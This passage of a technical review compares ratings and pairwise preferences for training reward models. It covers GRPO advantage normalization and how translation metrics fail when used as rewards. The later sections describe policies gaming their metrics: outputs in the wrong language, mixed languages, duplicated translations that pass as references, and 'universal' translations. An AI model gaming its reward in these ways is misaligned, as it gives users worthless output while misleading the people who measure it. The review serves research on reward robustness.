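| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, then regression | 92.2 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry on ratings turned into pairs | 92.9 |

Regression and the best version of Bradley-Terry performed almost equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of their preferences. They note that the scaled loss may also have succeeded because people seldom pick the wrong winner when one response is much better, so giving those pairs more weight reduces the influence of mistakes.

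Using both kinds of judgment gave the best result. Training on pairs derived from the ratings brought no improvement over regression alone (last row), which suggests that the comparisons contained information the ratings didn't. However, these differences are small, and with about 3,000 test items, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model. When they removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench's, the best model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3.

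The two kinds of data had a larger effect when the researchers used them to train a chatbot. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4-Turbo judged the results on three benchmarks, by rating single responses on MT Bench and by comparing responses on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard:

| | MT Bench (ratings) | AlpacaEval 2 (comparisons) | Arena Hard (comparisons) |
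|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Trained on comparisons | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Trained on ratings turned into pairs | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |

The two chatbots were almost equal when the judge rated them, but the one trained on comparisons was clearly ahead when the judge compared them. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which each model had the advantage under the protocol it was trained on. On Arena Hard, both chatbots did worse than before training.

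The reward models also produced different kinds of scores. A regression score near 4 means "perfectly helpful" on the scale used in training, so a developer can discard training examples that score low. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and they mean little unless compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

### The same ratings with a different loss

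A developer who has only ratings can still train on comparisons by treating the higher-rated of two outputs as the winner. Translation researchers have done this for years, so some studies that seem to favor preferences actually tested a different loss on absolute ratings.

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced a translation metric in two forms. One used regression to predict a score, while the other learned to represent the better of two translations as closer to the source and the reference than the worse one. The ranking form had the higher segment-level correlation in seven of eight language pairs with English as the source. For English–Kazakh, it reached 0.693, compared with 0.534 for the better regression model.

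However, the ranking model was trained on pairs made from direct assessments in earlier WMT data, the same kind of data used in the test. One regression model was trained on corrections to technical and medical translations, and the other on 12,000 translated customer-support messages. The ranking model may have done better because its training data was more relevant. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes later COMET models that included regression on direct assessments. COMET-22, which became a standard baseline, also uses regression.

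Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, returned to the pairwise loss. They made pairs from WMT's direct assessments when two scores were at least 25 points apart, and from MQM scores when they differed by at least 0.1. Their smallest model started from the same language model as COMET-22's regression version. These are the accuracies on WMT's 2022 data:

| Test data | Level | COMET-22 (regression) | ReMedy (pairwise) |
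|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | System | 82.8% | 85.8% |
| MQM | Segment | 54.5% | 55.4% |
| Direct assessment | System | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Direct assessment | Segment | 55.4% | 55.6% |

Tan and Monz attribute the improvement to learning from relative quality instead of noisy ratings, but ReMedy and COMET also differ in other ways. COMET processes the source, the reference and the translation separately before combining them, whereas ReMedy processes them together as one text. ReMedy may also have benefited from MQM training data, which would explain why it gained much more on the MQM test.

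The pairwise loss didn't work well by itself. In a test with a larger base model, the plain Bradley-Terry loss gave a system-level accuracy of 79.6%, and the average score climbed to 17. Tan and Monz write that raising all the scores lowers the loss, but the loss depends only on the differences between scores, so it merely allows the average to drift. They fixed the problem with a penalty on scores above 3 or below −3:

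$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + 0.1\,\big(\max(\hat r-3,\,0)^2+\max(-3-\hat r,\,0)^2\big)$$

averaged over the scores in the training data. Accuracy rose to 90.9%. Adding the difference between the human ratings as a margin raised segment-level accuracy from 54.9% to 55.2% but lowered system-level accuracy to 89.8%. Keeping the scores within a fixed range therefore mattered much more than recording how far apart the translations were.

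ReMedy's largest version was the most accurate metric on individual translations in WMT's 2024 MQM data, scoring 60.2%, compared with 58.5% and 57.6% for two regression metrics. On the 2024 ESA data, it scored 55.7%, behind the same two metrics at 56.5% and 56.3%. Tan and Monz attribute the difference mainly to Hindi and Icelandic, which ReMedy's base model handles less well.

A translation model trained on better and worse translations chosen using ReMedy scored 29.8 BLEU on the 2022 test, compared with 28.6 when they were chosen using the regression metric xCOMET. It also scored 0.1 points higher on xCOMET itself. These tests compare whole metrics with different base models, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss.

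### Scoring one output or reading two

A reward model trained on preferences can still score each output separately, as most Bradley-Terry models do. A pairwise reward model takes two outputs together as input and predicts which is better.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared three reward models built from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and trained on the same 61,000 pairs. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored each response separately, while PairRM and an LLM judge trained to name the better response read both together. All three were about 73% to 74% accurate on new pairs from the same dataset, so reading both responses together brought no clear benefit. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose labels derive from GPT-4's ratings of individual responses.

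The LLM judges did better than Bradley-Terry models on unfamiliar tasks, especially when they wrote out their reasoning first. Mahan and colleagues had each judge answer 32 times and took a majority vote, which isn't possible with a Bradley-Terry model. The judges' advantage may come from the reasoning and the extra computation, not from seeing two responses at once.

Wang and colleagues found that a judge trained to compare two responses did worse on RewardBench than every model that scored responses separately. The judge scored 88.1 when trained on the annotators' written explanations and 90.0 when trained only to name the winner. The researchers suggest that comparing is harder to learn because the model has to evaluate both responses before choosing.

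Reward models for images may be more accurate when they judge two images together. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) trained two reward models on preferences between generated images of vehicles, using the same image-recognition network for each. The model that took both images as input picked the preferred image 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the model that scored each image separately.

Pairwise models require a lot of computation when used in training. Scoring 16 responses to a prompt separately takes 16 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the model compares each pair in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which is also about image generation, found that smaller pairwise models often gave a different result when the order changed. It therefore used preferences to train a model that scores one image at a time.

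*CE-RM* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter LLM judge, which scores each response separately, beat larger pairwise judges overall despite much less training data. But the judges were trained on different data, and one of the benchmarks, RewardBench 2, can't test pairwise judges.

### Why the results differ

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, isolate the effect of the loss by giving both methods identical numerical ratings. One method predicts each rating. The other predicts the difference between two ratings for the same prompt, with the loss

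$$\big((\hat r_B-\hat r_A)-(r_B-r_A)\big)^2$$

Predictions of 12 and 13 for translations rated 2 and 3, which ordinary regression penalizes heavily, have a loss of zero here.

Lee and colleagues assume that the average rating is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the response and one that depends only on the prompt. In translation, for example, a difficult sentence could lower the ratings of all its translations. Ordinary regression has to learn both parts. If the reward model can't represent the prompt's effect, trying to fit it can distort the estimated effect of the response. Subtracting two ratings for the same prompt removes the prompt's effect, but it can also make the estimates less precise. The researchers prove that, for reward models that are linear in known features, either method can be better, depending on how large the distortion is and how much the features differ between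 responses to the same prompt.

This helps to explain the TED result. Kreutzer and colleagues tested their reward models on translations of different sentences, so predicting which sentences were hard helped, and only regression trained the models to do that directly. RewardBench tests only whether a model can pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, so predicting how hard the prompt is doesn't help there.

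The amount of data and the size of the model probably matter too. The TED networks had to learn what a good translation is from a few hundred human judgments and many BLEU scores. A 70-billion-parameter language model has already learned most of what separates a good answer from a bad one, and either kind of judgment may be enough to elicit that knowledge.

The quality of the judgments had a larger effect than their format in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry differed by 0.3 points, but the combined model fell from 93.7 to 92.3 when the researchers kept all the annotators' answers and the pairs on which those answers differed widely. Although filtering removed disputed pairs, it helped most with close decisions, raising accuracy from 82.2% to 85.7% in the category that pairs a good response with a great one.

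## Does training need an absolute scale?

Comparisons don't fix the level of a reward model's scores for each input. This isn't a serious problem for common policy training objectives, because they use only differences between the scores of outputs for the same input.

### Why the level cancels

Developers usually want a policy that earns a high reward without moving too far from the model they started with, called the reference policy. For an input $x$, they look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

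$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Adding 10 to the reward of every possible output raises every policy's average reward by 10, so it can't change which policy is best.

The exact solution shows the same thing. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's outputs, so the objective equals

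$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state this result for any two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each input.

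Suppose the reference policy writes translation A of the "impatient advocate" sentence 60% of the time and translation B 40% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1:

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Best policy's probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 64% |
| 12 | 13 | 64% |
| 2 | 4 | 83% |

This objective depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, not on their overall level, so it needs more than the order of the outputs. Multiplying every reward by the same factor is harmless, because multiplying $\beta$ by that factor cancels the change. But if a one-point gap means more on some inputs than on others, training will move the policy too far on some and not far enough on others.

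Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the reward as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Direct preference optimization substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The $\beta\log Z(x)$ term cancels because both outputs answer the same input, so the method trains the policy directly on pairs.

### A small gap can count as much as a large one

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) goes further and discards the size of the gaps too. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same input, typically 4 to 16. Each output's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

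$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean is harmless when each reward depends only on its own output, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, explain. It makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The division is more controversial. Take two groups of four outputs:

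| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, first group | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Rewards, second group | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Advantages, both groups | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The gaps in the second group are 20 times as large, but both groups push the policy equally hard.

If a gap of 0.01 reflects a real difference in quality, this lets the policy keep improving after all its outputs have become good. But if the four outputs are equally good and the judge's scores vary at random, the division turns that noise into full-sized advantages. It also amplifies consistent biases, so a judge that gives darker images an extra 0.01 could steadily push an image generator toward making dark images.

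### Pref-GRPO

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, observed something like this and called it an "illusory advantage". They used GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with each of two reward models that score one image at a time. With UnifiedReward, the scores rose while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. HPSv2's scores were closer together within each group, which fits the explanation.

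The researchers replaced the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in a group of eight, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. They also tested a control in which UnifiedReward's own scores decided each comparison. Both benchmarks in the table measure how well images match their prompts:

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
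| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores, turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Win rates worked better, but the explanation is incomplete, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation. Four outputs with a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as before. A trivial difference between outputs still affects training as much as a large one, unless the judge's comparisons are so inconsistent that every output wins equally often.

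Win rates change the result when scores are unevenly spaced. Rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.99 give advantages of −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70, so one high score makes the other three outputs less likely. With win rates, the third output gets a positive advantage instead. In the control, this kind of change accounted for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench. Wang and colleagues report that it also greatly reduced the drift toward dark images.

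The other 5.1 points came with the pairwise judge, a different model called UnifiedReward-Think. It may judge better because it compares two images or because it is a better model. Training was fairly robust to errors in its verdicts, since randomly flipping 10% of them lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.92.

### Keeping only the order

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *GOPO*. They trust how a reward model ranks outputs more than the size of the gaps between its scores, so they want training to amplify small differences. Their method gives the best output in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly between them. Both groups in the example would get advantages of −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2.

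In tests on summarization and chat, the method reached GRPO's final reward on held-out prompts in fewer training steps, and an LLM judge usually preferred its outputs to GRPO's at the same step. Some of this speed may come from larger updates, because in groups of eight the method's advantages are about 1.3 times as large as GRPO's, and its policy moved away from the reference policy faster.

Amplifying small differences helps only if the judge gets them right. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge score the same outputs repeatedly. Its scores for a single output varied about as much as the scores of different outputs in a group. They argue that the problem gets worse as the policy improves, because its outputs become more alike.

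They recommend ranking the outputs in a tournament. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 comparisons, while their more efficient design takes 14. In that design, the judge first compares each output with one reference output to get a rough order. A knockout tournament then pairs strong outputs with weak ones, so that the best two don't meet in the first round. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same kind of tournament and converts the final ranks to evenly spaced rewards before applying GRPO's division, so every group of four gets the advantages in the table above.

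Comparing outputs may not help judges separate those of nearly equal quality, though. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had LLM judges score, rank and compare attempts at landing a simulated spacecraft. When two attempts were nearly tied, the judges' accuracy in picking the better one was close to chance in every format.

### Dropping the division

Another remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The second group's advantages are then 20 times as large as the first group's.

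This also changes how much each prompt counts. When rewards are simply right or wrong and the policy succeeds with probability $p$, GRPO weights a small improvement in $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). An improvement at 99% therefore counts five times as much as the same improvement at 50%, while Dr. GRPO weights the two equally.

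In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a model recommended lists of items, and the reward was the share of people who had named the same item. If one list in a group matched an item that only one of 40 people had named, and the other lists matched nothing, dividing rewards within the group gave that single vote as much weight as a match with all 40. One training run diverged after about 850 steps. Another run with controls on length trained normally, and dividing within each group even helped, so the paper treats the first run as a worst case.

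A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts. If the two groups in the example made up a batch, the first group's advantages would run from −0.09 to 0.09 and the second's from −1.9 to 1.9. This keeps the size of the updates stable but preserves the difference between small and large gaps. It works only if a gap of a given size means roughly the same thing on different prompts.

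### A direct comparison

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested most of these options in one setup. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long research reports, with a larger language model as the judge. In their tournaments, the judge picks winners from small groups over several rounds, and each win earns a point. They tried ten versions. The untrained model scored 32.1.

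| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One score per report, no division | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| One score per report, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores on several criteria, no division | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Scores on several criteria, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores on several criteria, each normalized separately | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten versions | 47.1 | 51.8 |
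| Tournament, best version | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Dropping the division did not consistently help. Relative rewards beat ordinary scores, but absolute scores with each criterion normalized separately did as well as win rates by the second checkpoint. The average tournament was only about a point better than either.

The tournament figures are also noisy. Each comes from a single training run, and repeating the two-way tournament four times instead of three raised the later score from 47.8 to 55.0, which is hard to explain except by luck. The same model judged outputs during training and scored the final reports, so the policy may have partly learned that model's scoring biases.

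Training also took longer with comparisons, taking 89 hours with all pairs and 68 hours with three repeats of the two-way tournament, compared with an average of 11 hours with separate scores.

### Adding rewards together

Adding two rewards requires knowing how many points of one are worth a point of the other. Neither reward needs a meaningful zero, because a constant added to either one still cancels.

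GRPO's division can hide this problem. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two outputs scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If the worse output passes neither test, GRPO gives the better output the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. Their method normalizes each test's reward within the group before adding the rewards together, so passing both tests earns twice the advantage of passing one. They also used GRPO without the division to train a model to call software tools. The model learned to make correct calls but failed to learn the required format. Correctness scores ran from −3 to 3, and format scores only from 0 to 1.

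However, normalizing first gives every reward the same influence, even when the outputs barely differ on one of them. Reusing the numbers from the earlier example as scores for accuracy and style:

| | Accuracy | Style | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.2 | 0.93 | −1.34 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.4 | 0.92 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0 |
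| Output 4 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.34 | 0 |

A trivial difference in style cancels a large difference in accuracy. Whether this is right depends on what the rating points mean, and neither normalization nor a ranking can determine that.

Liu and colleagues also found that policies tend to optimize the easier reward even when the harder one has a larger weight. Training worked better when the easier reward counted only if the harder one passed a threshold, which requires measuring the harder reward on an absolute scale.

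### When every output is bad

A group of four terrible outputs can have the same win rates as a group of four excellent ones. Group-relative training on the terrible group would reinforce the least bad output, just as it would reinforce translation B of the "impatient advocate" sentence.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO gave positive advantages to some failed outputs. The policy judged which of two programs was correct and received −1 or −2 for a wrong verdict. In one group the average reward was −1.125, so a wrong verdict that received −1 had an advantage of +0.125. In one early batch, 18% of the outputs were failures with positive advantages.

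The proposed fix is to subtract the group's mean or a fixed threshold for correctness, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0, the same wrong verdict gets −1. Training can now make every output in a group less likely, which leaves more probability for outputs the policy hasn't tried.

The results were mixed. After training on code, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 65.5% on code but rose from 60.2% to 61.7% on math. After training on math, it fell from 63.0% to 61.5% on math and barely changed on code. A modest effect makes sense because subtracting a fixed number from every reward changes the noise in the updates but not their average direction.

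A developer who wants to know whether every output for a prompt is bad, perhaps to drop the prompt or ask an expert, needs absolute ratings even if training does not.

### Filtering, tracking and single outputs

A ranking is enough to pick the best output for each prompt, but keeping every output that is good enough requires a cutoff that means the same thing on every prompt. For problems with right and wrong answers, Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers labeled correct or incorrect and predict the probability that a new answer is correct. Developers can use that probability to filter training data.

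Comparing a policy's performance across prompts also requires a common scale, for example to find the prompts where the policy is still weak and train it more on them.

Win rates within a group also can't be used to track progress, because they always average 50%, however good the policy becomes. Yang and colleagues therefore used a separate evaluation, not the tournament rewards, to judge whether training had worked. Comparing each new policy with a fixed older one would show progress without ratings, at least until the new policy won nearly every time. As with WMT's systems from different years, the comparison needs both policies' outputs for the same inputs.

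Learning from a log with one output per input, such as the eBay shoppers' star ratings, is harder still. The formula for the best policy makes an output more likely only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$. In the first example, with rewards of 2 and 3, that threshold is 2.52, so B becomes more likely and A less likely. If the log contains only translation B and its score of 3, the developer can't tell whether 3 is above the threshold. The developer has to estimate what a typical output for that sentence would score, usually from the scores of other sentences' outputs, which requires scores that are comparable across inputs.

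### Order, gaps and levels

The choice between ratings and rankings hides a middle case, in which the sizes of the gaps matter but the level doesn't:

| Use | What the judgments must provide |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several outputs; training on ranks or win rates | Order within each input |
| GRPO with the division | Relative sizes of the gaps within each input |
| KL-regularized training on a reward; GRPO without the division | Gaps that are comparable across inputs |
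| Adding several rewards | Gaps in a common unit |
| Filtering by quality; noticing that every output is bad; finding weak prompts; tracking progress without a fixed opponent; learning from single logged outputs | Calibrated levels |

Only the last row needs calibrated ratings, and some of its uses need just one point on the scale, such as the threshold for an acceptable output. If a judge ranks four outputs and says that even the best is unacceptable, that is enough to discard the whole group.

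## What happens when a translation metric becomes the reward?

Every use in that table requires the scores to stay accurate as the policy changes, but scores from translation metrics often don't. A metric can closely match human judgments on ordinary translations and still give high scores to bad ones once a system learns to maximize it.

### How rare mistakes become common

Suppose a metric scores nearly all translations accurately but overrates one kind of bad translation, which the starting model produces once in 1,000 attempts. A test set of 1,000 translations would contain about one example, too few to affect the metric's measured accuracy. But optimization can make these bad translations common. By the earlier formula with $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces them 13% of the time if they score 5 points higher than all the others, and 96% of the time if they score 10 points higher.

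The same thing happens without training if a developer samples many translations and keeps the highest-scoring one. Ten samples include at least one of the bad translations 1% of the time, and 1,000 samples do so 63% of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, known as over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller reward models learned from its preferences. As a policy optimized one of the smaller models, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When the policy simply picked the best of several samples, the large model's score followed the curve

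$$d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back where it started at $d=a/b$. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline.

### From BLEU to neural metrics

An early sign of trouble came from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), in which Wu, Schuster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a sentence-level metric related to BLEU. On English–French, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating on a scale from 0 to 6 went from 4.46 to 4.44. They pointed out that the BLEU gain was small and that people had rated only 500 sentences, so the result is better evidence that the training didn't help than that it made translations worse.

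Developers still use such metrics as rewards. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a report on translation for 1,600 languages, describes training a model with the average of BLEU and chrF++ as the reward. When the training data followed narrow templates, the model improved on similar data but generalized poorly. Training on more varied data fixed this.

Neural metrics agree with human judgments better than BLEU does, but their weaknesses are harder to notice. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found two in the neural metric COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding generates many translations of a sentence, scores each one as if the others were its references, and keeps the one with the highest average score. With COMET as the metric, the chosen translations contained more wrong numbers and names than those from ordinary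 decoding, because such errors barely lowered the score. Training COMET on artificial examples of these errors did not fully solve the problem.

Training a system on a metric can exploit the metric's flaws further than using it to select translations. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems on several metrics, including BLEURT, a neural metric that compares a translation with a reference. Some systems learned to produce "universal" translations, which BLEURT scored highly regardless of the source sentence. Ordinary test sets would not reveal this flaw because they don't contain the same fluent, irrelevant translation for every source sentence.

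### The metric and its relatives

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) found in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that evaluating with a second metric isn't enough to catch these problems. When they compared metric scores with human ratings, neural metrics overrated translations selected using another neural metric, as well as those selected using the same metric. Pombal and colleagues (2025) call the problem "metric interference" in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, and found that it also reduces a metric's agreement with human raters on individual translations.

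Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues (2025), in *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task*, provide figures from a real system. They first fine-tuned a model on preferences derived from COMET. Later they had it write 128 translations of each segment, kept the eight that CometKiwi scored highest, and chose among those by MBR decoding with xCOMET. These are the changes that each step made in three metrics, all used without references:

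| | xCOMET | ReMedy | MetricX error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferences | +0.015 | +0.008 | −0.90 |
| Selecting with CometKiwi and xCOMET | +0.078 | +0.002 | −0.25 |

Selection raised xCOMET more than five times as much as fine-tuning did, but raised ReMedy less than a third as much. The two metrics use different scales, so the comparison between steps is more informative than the size of either gain. Guttmann and colleagues warn that xCOMET can't evaluate the final system fairly. An evaluation using only xCOMET would have made selection look like by far the most valuable step.

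### Learning to answer in the wrong language

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) show in *Mending the Holes* how badly training on a single metric can go. They wanted to improve translation into languages with few human translations to learn from, so they used MetricX without reference translations as the reward. Their MetricX scores range from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

MetricX scored a Korean translation of one English sentence at −2.36 and an English paraphrase at −3.08, although the model was supposed to translate the sentence into Chinese. Those scores correspond to two or three minor errors under MQM's weights. MetricX's input doesn't name the requested language, so its scores can't reflect that both outputs are useless.

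After training on MetricX alone, the share of the model's translations in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. The researchers then added two checks. The first gives a translation the minimum reward of −25 if software detects the wrong language. The second matches words in the source with words in the translation and rewards the translation for covering the source without adding anything.

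| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The reference translations averaged 62 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU. Both quality scores are for translation from seven languages, and in the xCOMET column, outputs in the wrong language receive the lowest possible score.

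In the third row, the language check removed the obvious failure and xCOMET rose above its starting value, but spBLEU stayed below its starting value. The translations now contained too much text, which xCOMET did not penalize enough, so a developer who looked only at neural metrics would have missed the problem.

The second check could teach the model to mix languages, because it rewards word matches and words copied from the source match the source perfectly. The language detector often missed such mixtures, so Liu and colleagues added another program that finds and removes the foreign words before scoring. Raising the weight of the word-matching reward from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, but a weight of 25 lowered it to 16.7.

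A much smaller model learned a stranger exploit, which was to write its translation twice in every output. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and it reads the source, translation and reference as one piece of text, so the second copy looked like a reference that matched the first perfectly. The larger models never did this, so testing a reward on one policy may not reveal the flaws another will exploit.

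People compared the model trained with both checks to the original. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and called 34% ties. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%. The improvement is therefore real, but nobody judged the version trained with only the language check, so the comparison doesn't show how much the word matching contributed.

Not every metric misses the same errors. When Kocmi and colleagues gave CometKiwi copies of the source text instead of translations, it scored them 0.23 on average, compared with 0.55 for human translations.

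### First by metrics, lower by people

WMT's 2025 evaluation showed a milder version of the problem in a competitive system. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, ranked first by automatic metrics in every human-evaluated language pair except English–Bhojpuri, but human evaluators ranked it lower in nearly all of them.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe the training. The model first learned from translations by larger models and from earlier WMT data. They then trained it with GRPO on the reward

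$$r = 0.2\,\text{BLEU} + 0.4\,\text{xCOMET} + 0.4\,\text{DeepSeek}$$

where the last term is a score from DeepSeek-V3, used as an LLM judge. A KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point. The same reward then trained a second model, which selects or combines five candidate translations, so the final output had gone through two rounds of optimization.

The organizers' automatic ranking, AutoRank, averages five scores from xCOMET, CometKiwi, MetricX and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody knew whether these metrics were reliable, AutoRank uses only chrF++. The reward and the ranking therefore both used metrics from the xCOMET family and LLM judging.

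Leaving out the human translations, this is where average human scores placed Shy-hunyuan-MT among the 18 to 20 systems that people judged in each language pair:

| Position | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| 1st | English–Korean |
| 2nd | English–Chinese, English–Czech, English–Russian |
| 3rd | Czech–Ukrainian, English–Serbian |
| 4th | English–Icelandic, English–Italian, English–Ukrainian, Japanese–Chinese |
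| 5th | Czech–German, English–Estonian, English–Maasai |
| 7th | English–Japanese |
| 13th | English–Egyptian Arabic |
| 18th (last) | English–Bhojpuri |

People agreed that the model was good, but not that it was the best. Its median position was fourth, which is still impressive for a small model. It beat GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 in English–Czech and ranked first among small, open models in 10 language pairs.

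Kocmi and colleagues write that the discrepancy "may be due to" training on xCOMET and an LLM judge. They add that other systems also fell after human evaluation, including at least some that had used metrics in training or to select outputs. The suspicion is reasonable, but human judges never evaluated a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without those rewards.

The individual scores support the suspicion. The AutoRank components below come from Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, and cover four English–Czech systems, including Laniqo's, which had selected its translations with CometKiwi and xCOMET:

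| | People | GPT-4.1 | Command A | MetricX | xCOMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 91.5 | 83.8 | −6.2 | 0.574 | 0.633 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 87.1 | 89.4 | 83.7 | −5.5 | 0.639 | 0.658 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 81.4 | −6.5 | 0.565 | 0.628 |
| Laniqo | 66.1 | 69.9 | 67.3 | −6.5 | 0.608 | 0.643 |

Both LLM judges ranked the four systems in the same order as people did. All three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, and xCOMET and CometKiwi ranked Laniqo second. Among all 42 systems in that language pair, xCOMET ranked Laniqo second and GPT-4.1 ranked it thirtieth.

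But LLM judges can have the same problem. In English–Estonian translation, Command A scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro (78.8 to 74.1), while people scored Shy-hunyuan-MT well below it (70.3 to 78.8).

Two of the largest falls probably have other causes. In Egyptian Arabic, people gave Shy-hunyuan-MT an average of 3.2 out of 100, but several other strong systems also scored below 4, probably because they tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead. In Bhojpuri, it came last with 1.7, but its automatic rank was already poor.

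### Metric training can still help

CommandA-WMT can be roughly compared with Command A, the language model it was built from. Its developers trained Command A on preferences, had it reason step by step and used MetricX to choose among 20 translations. People judged both models in eight language pairs. AutoRank improved in all eight, and the human score improved in six, including a rise from 76.4 to 82.6 in English–Czech.

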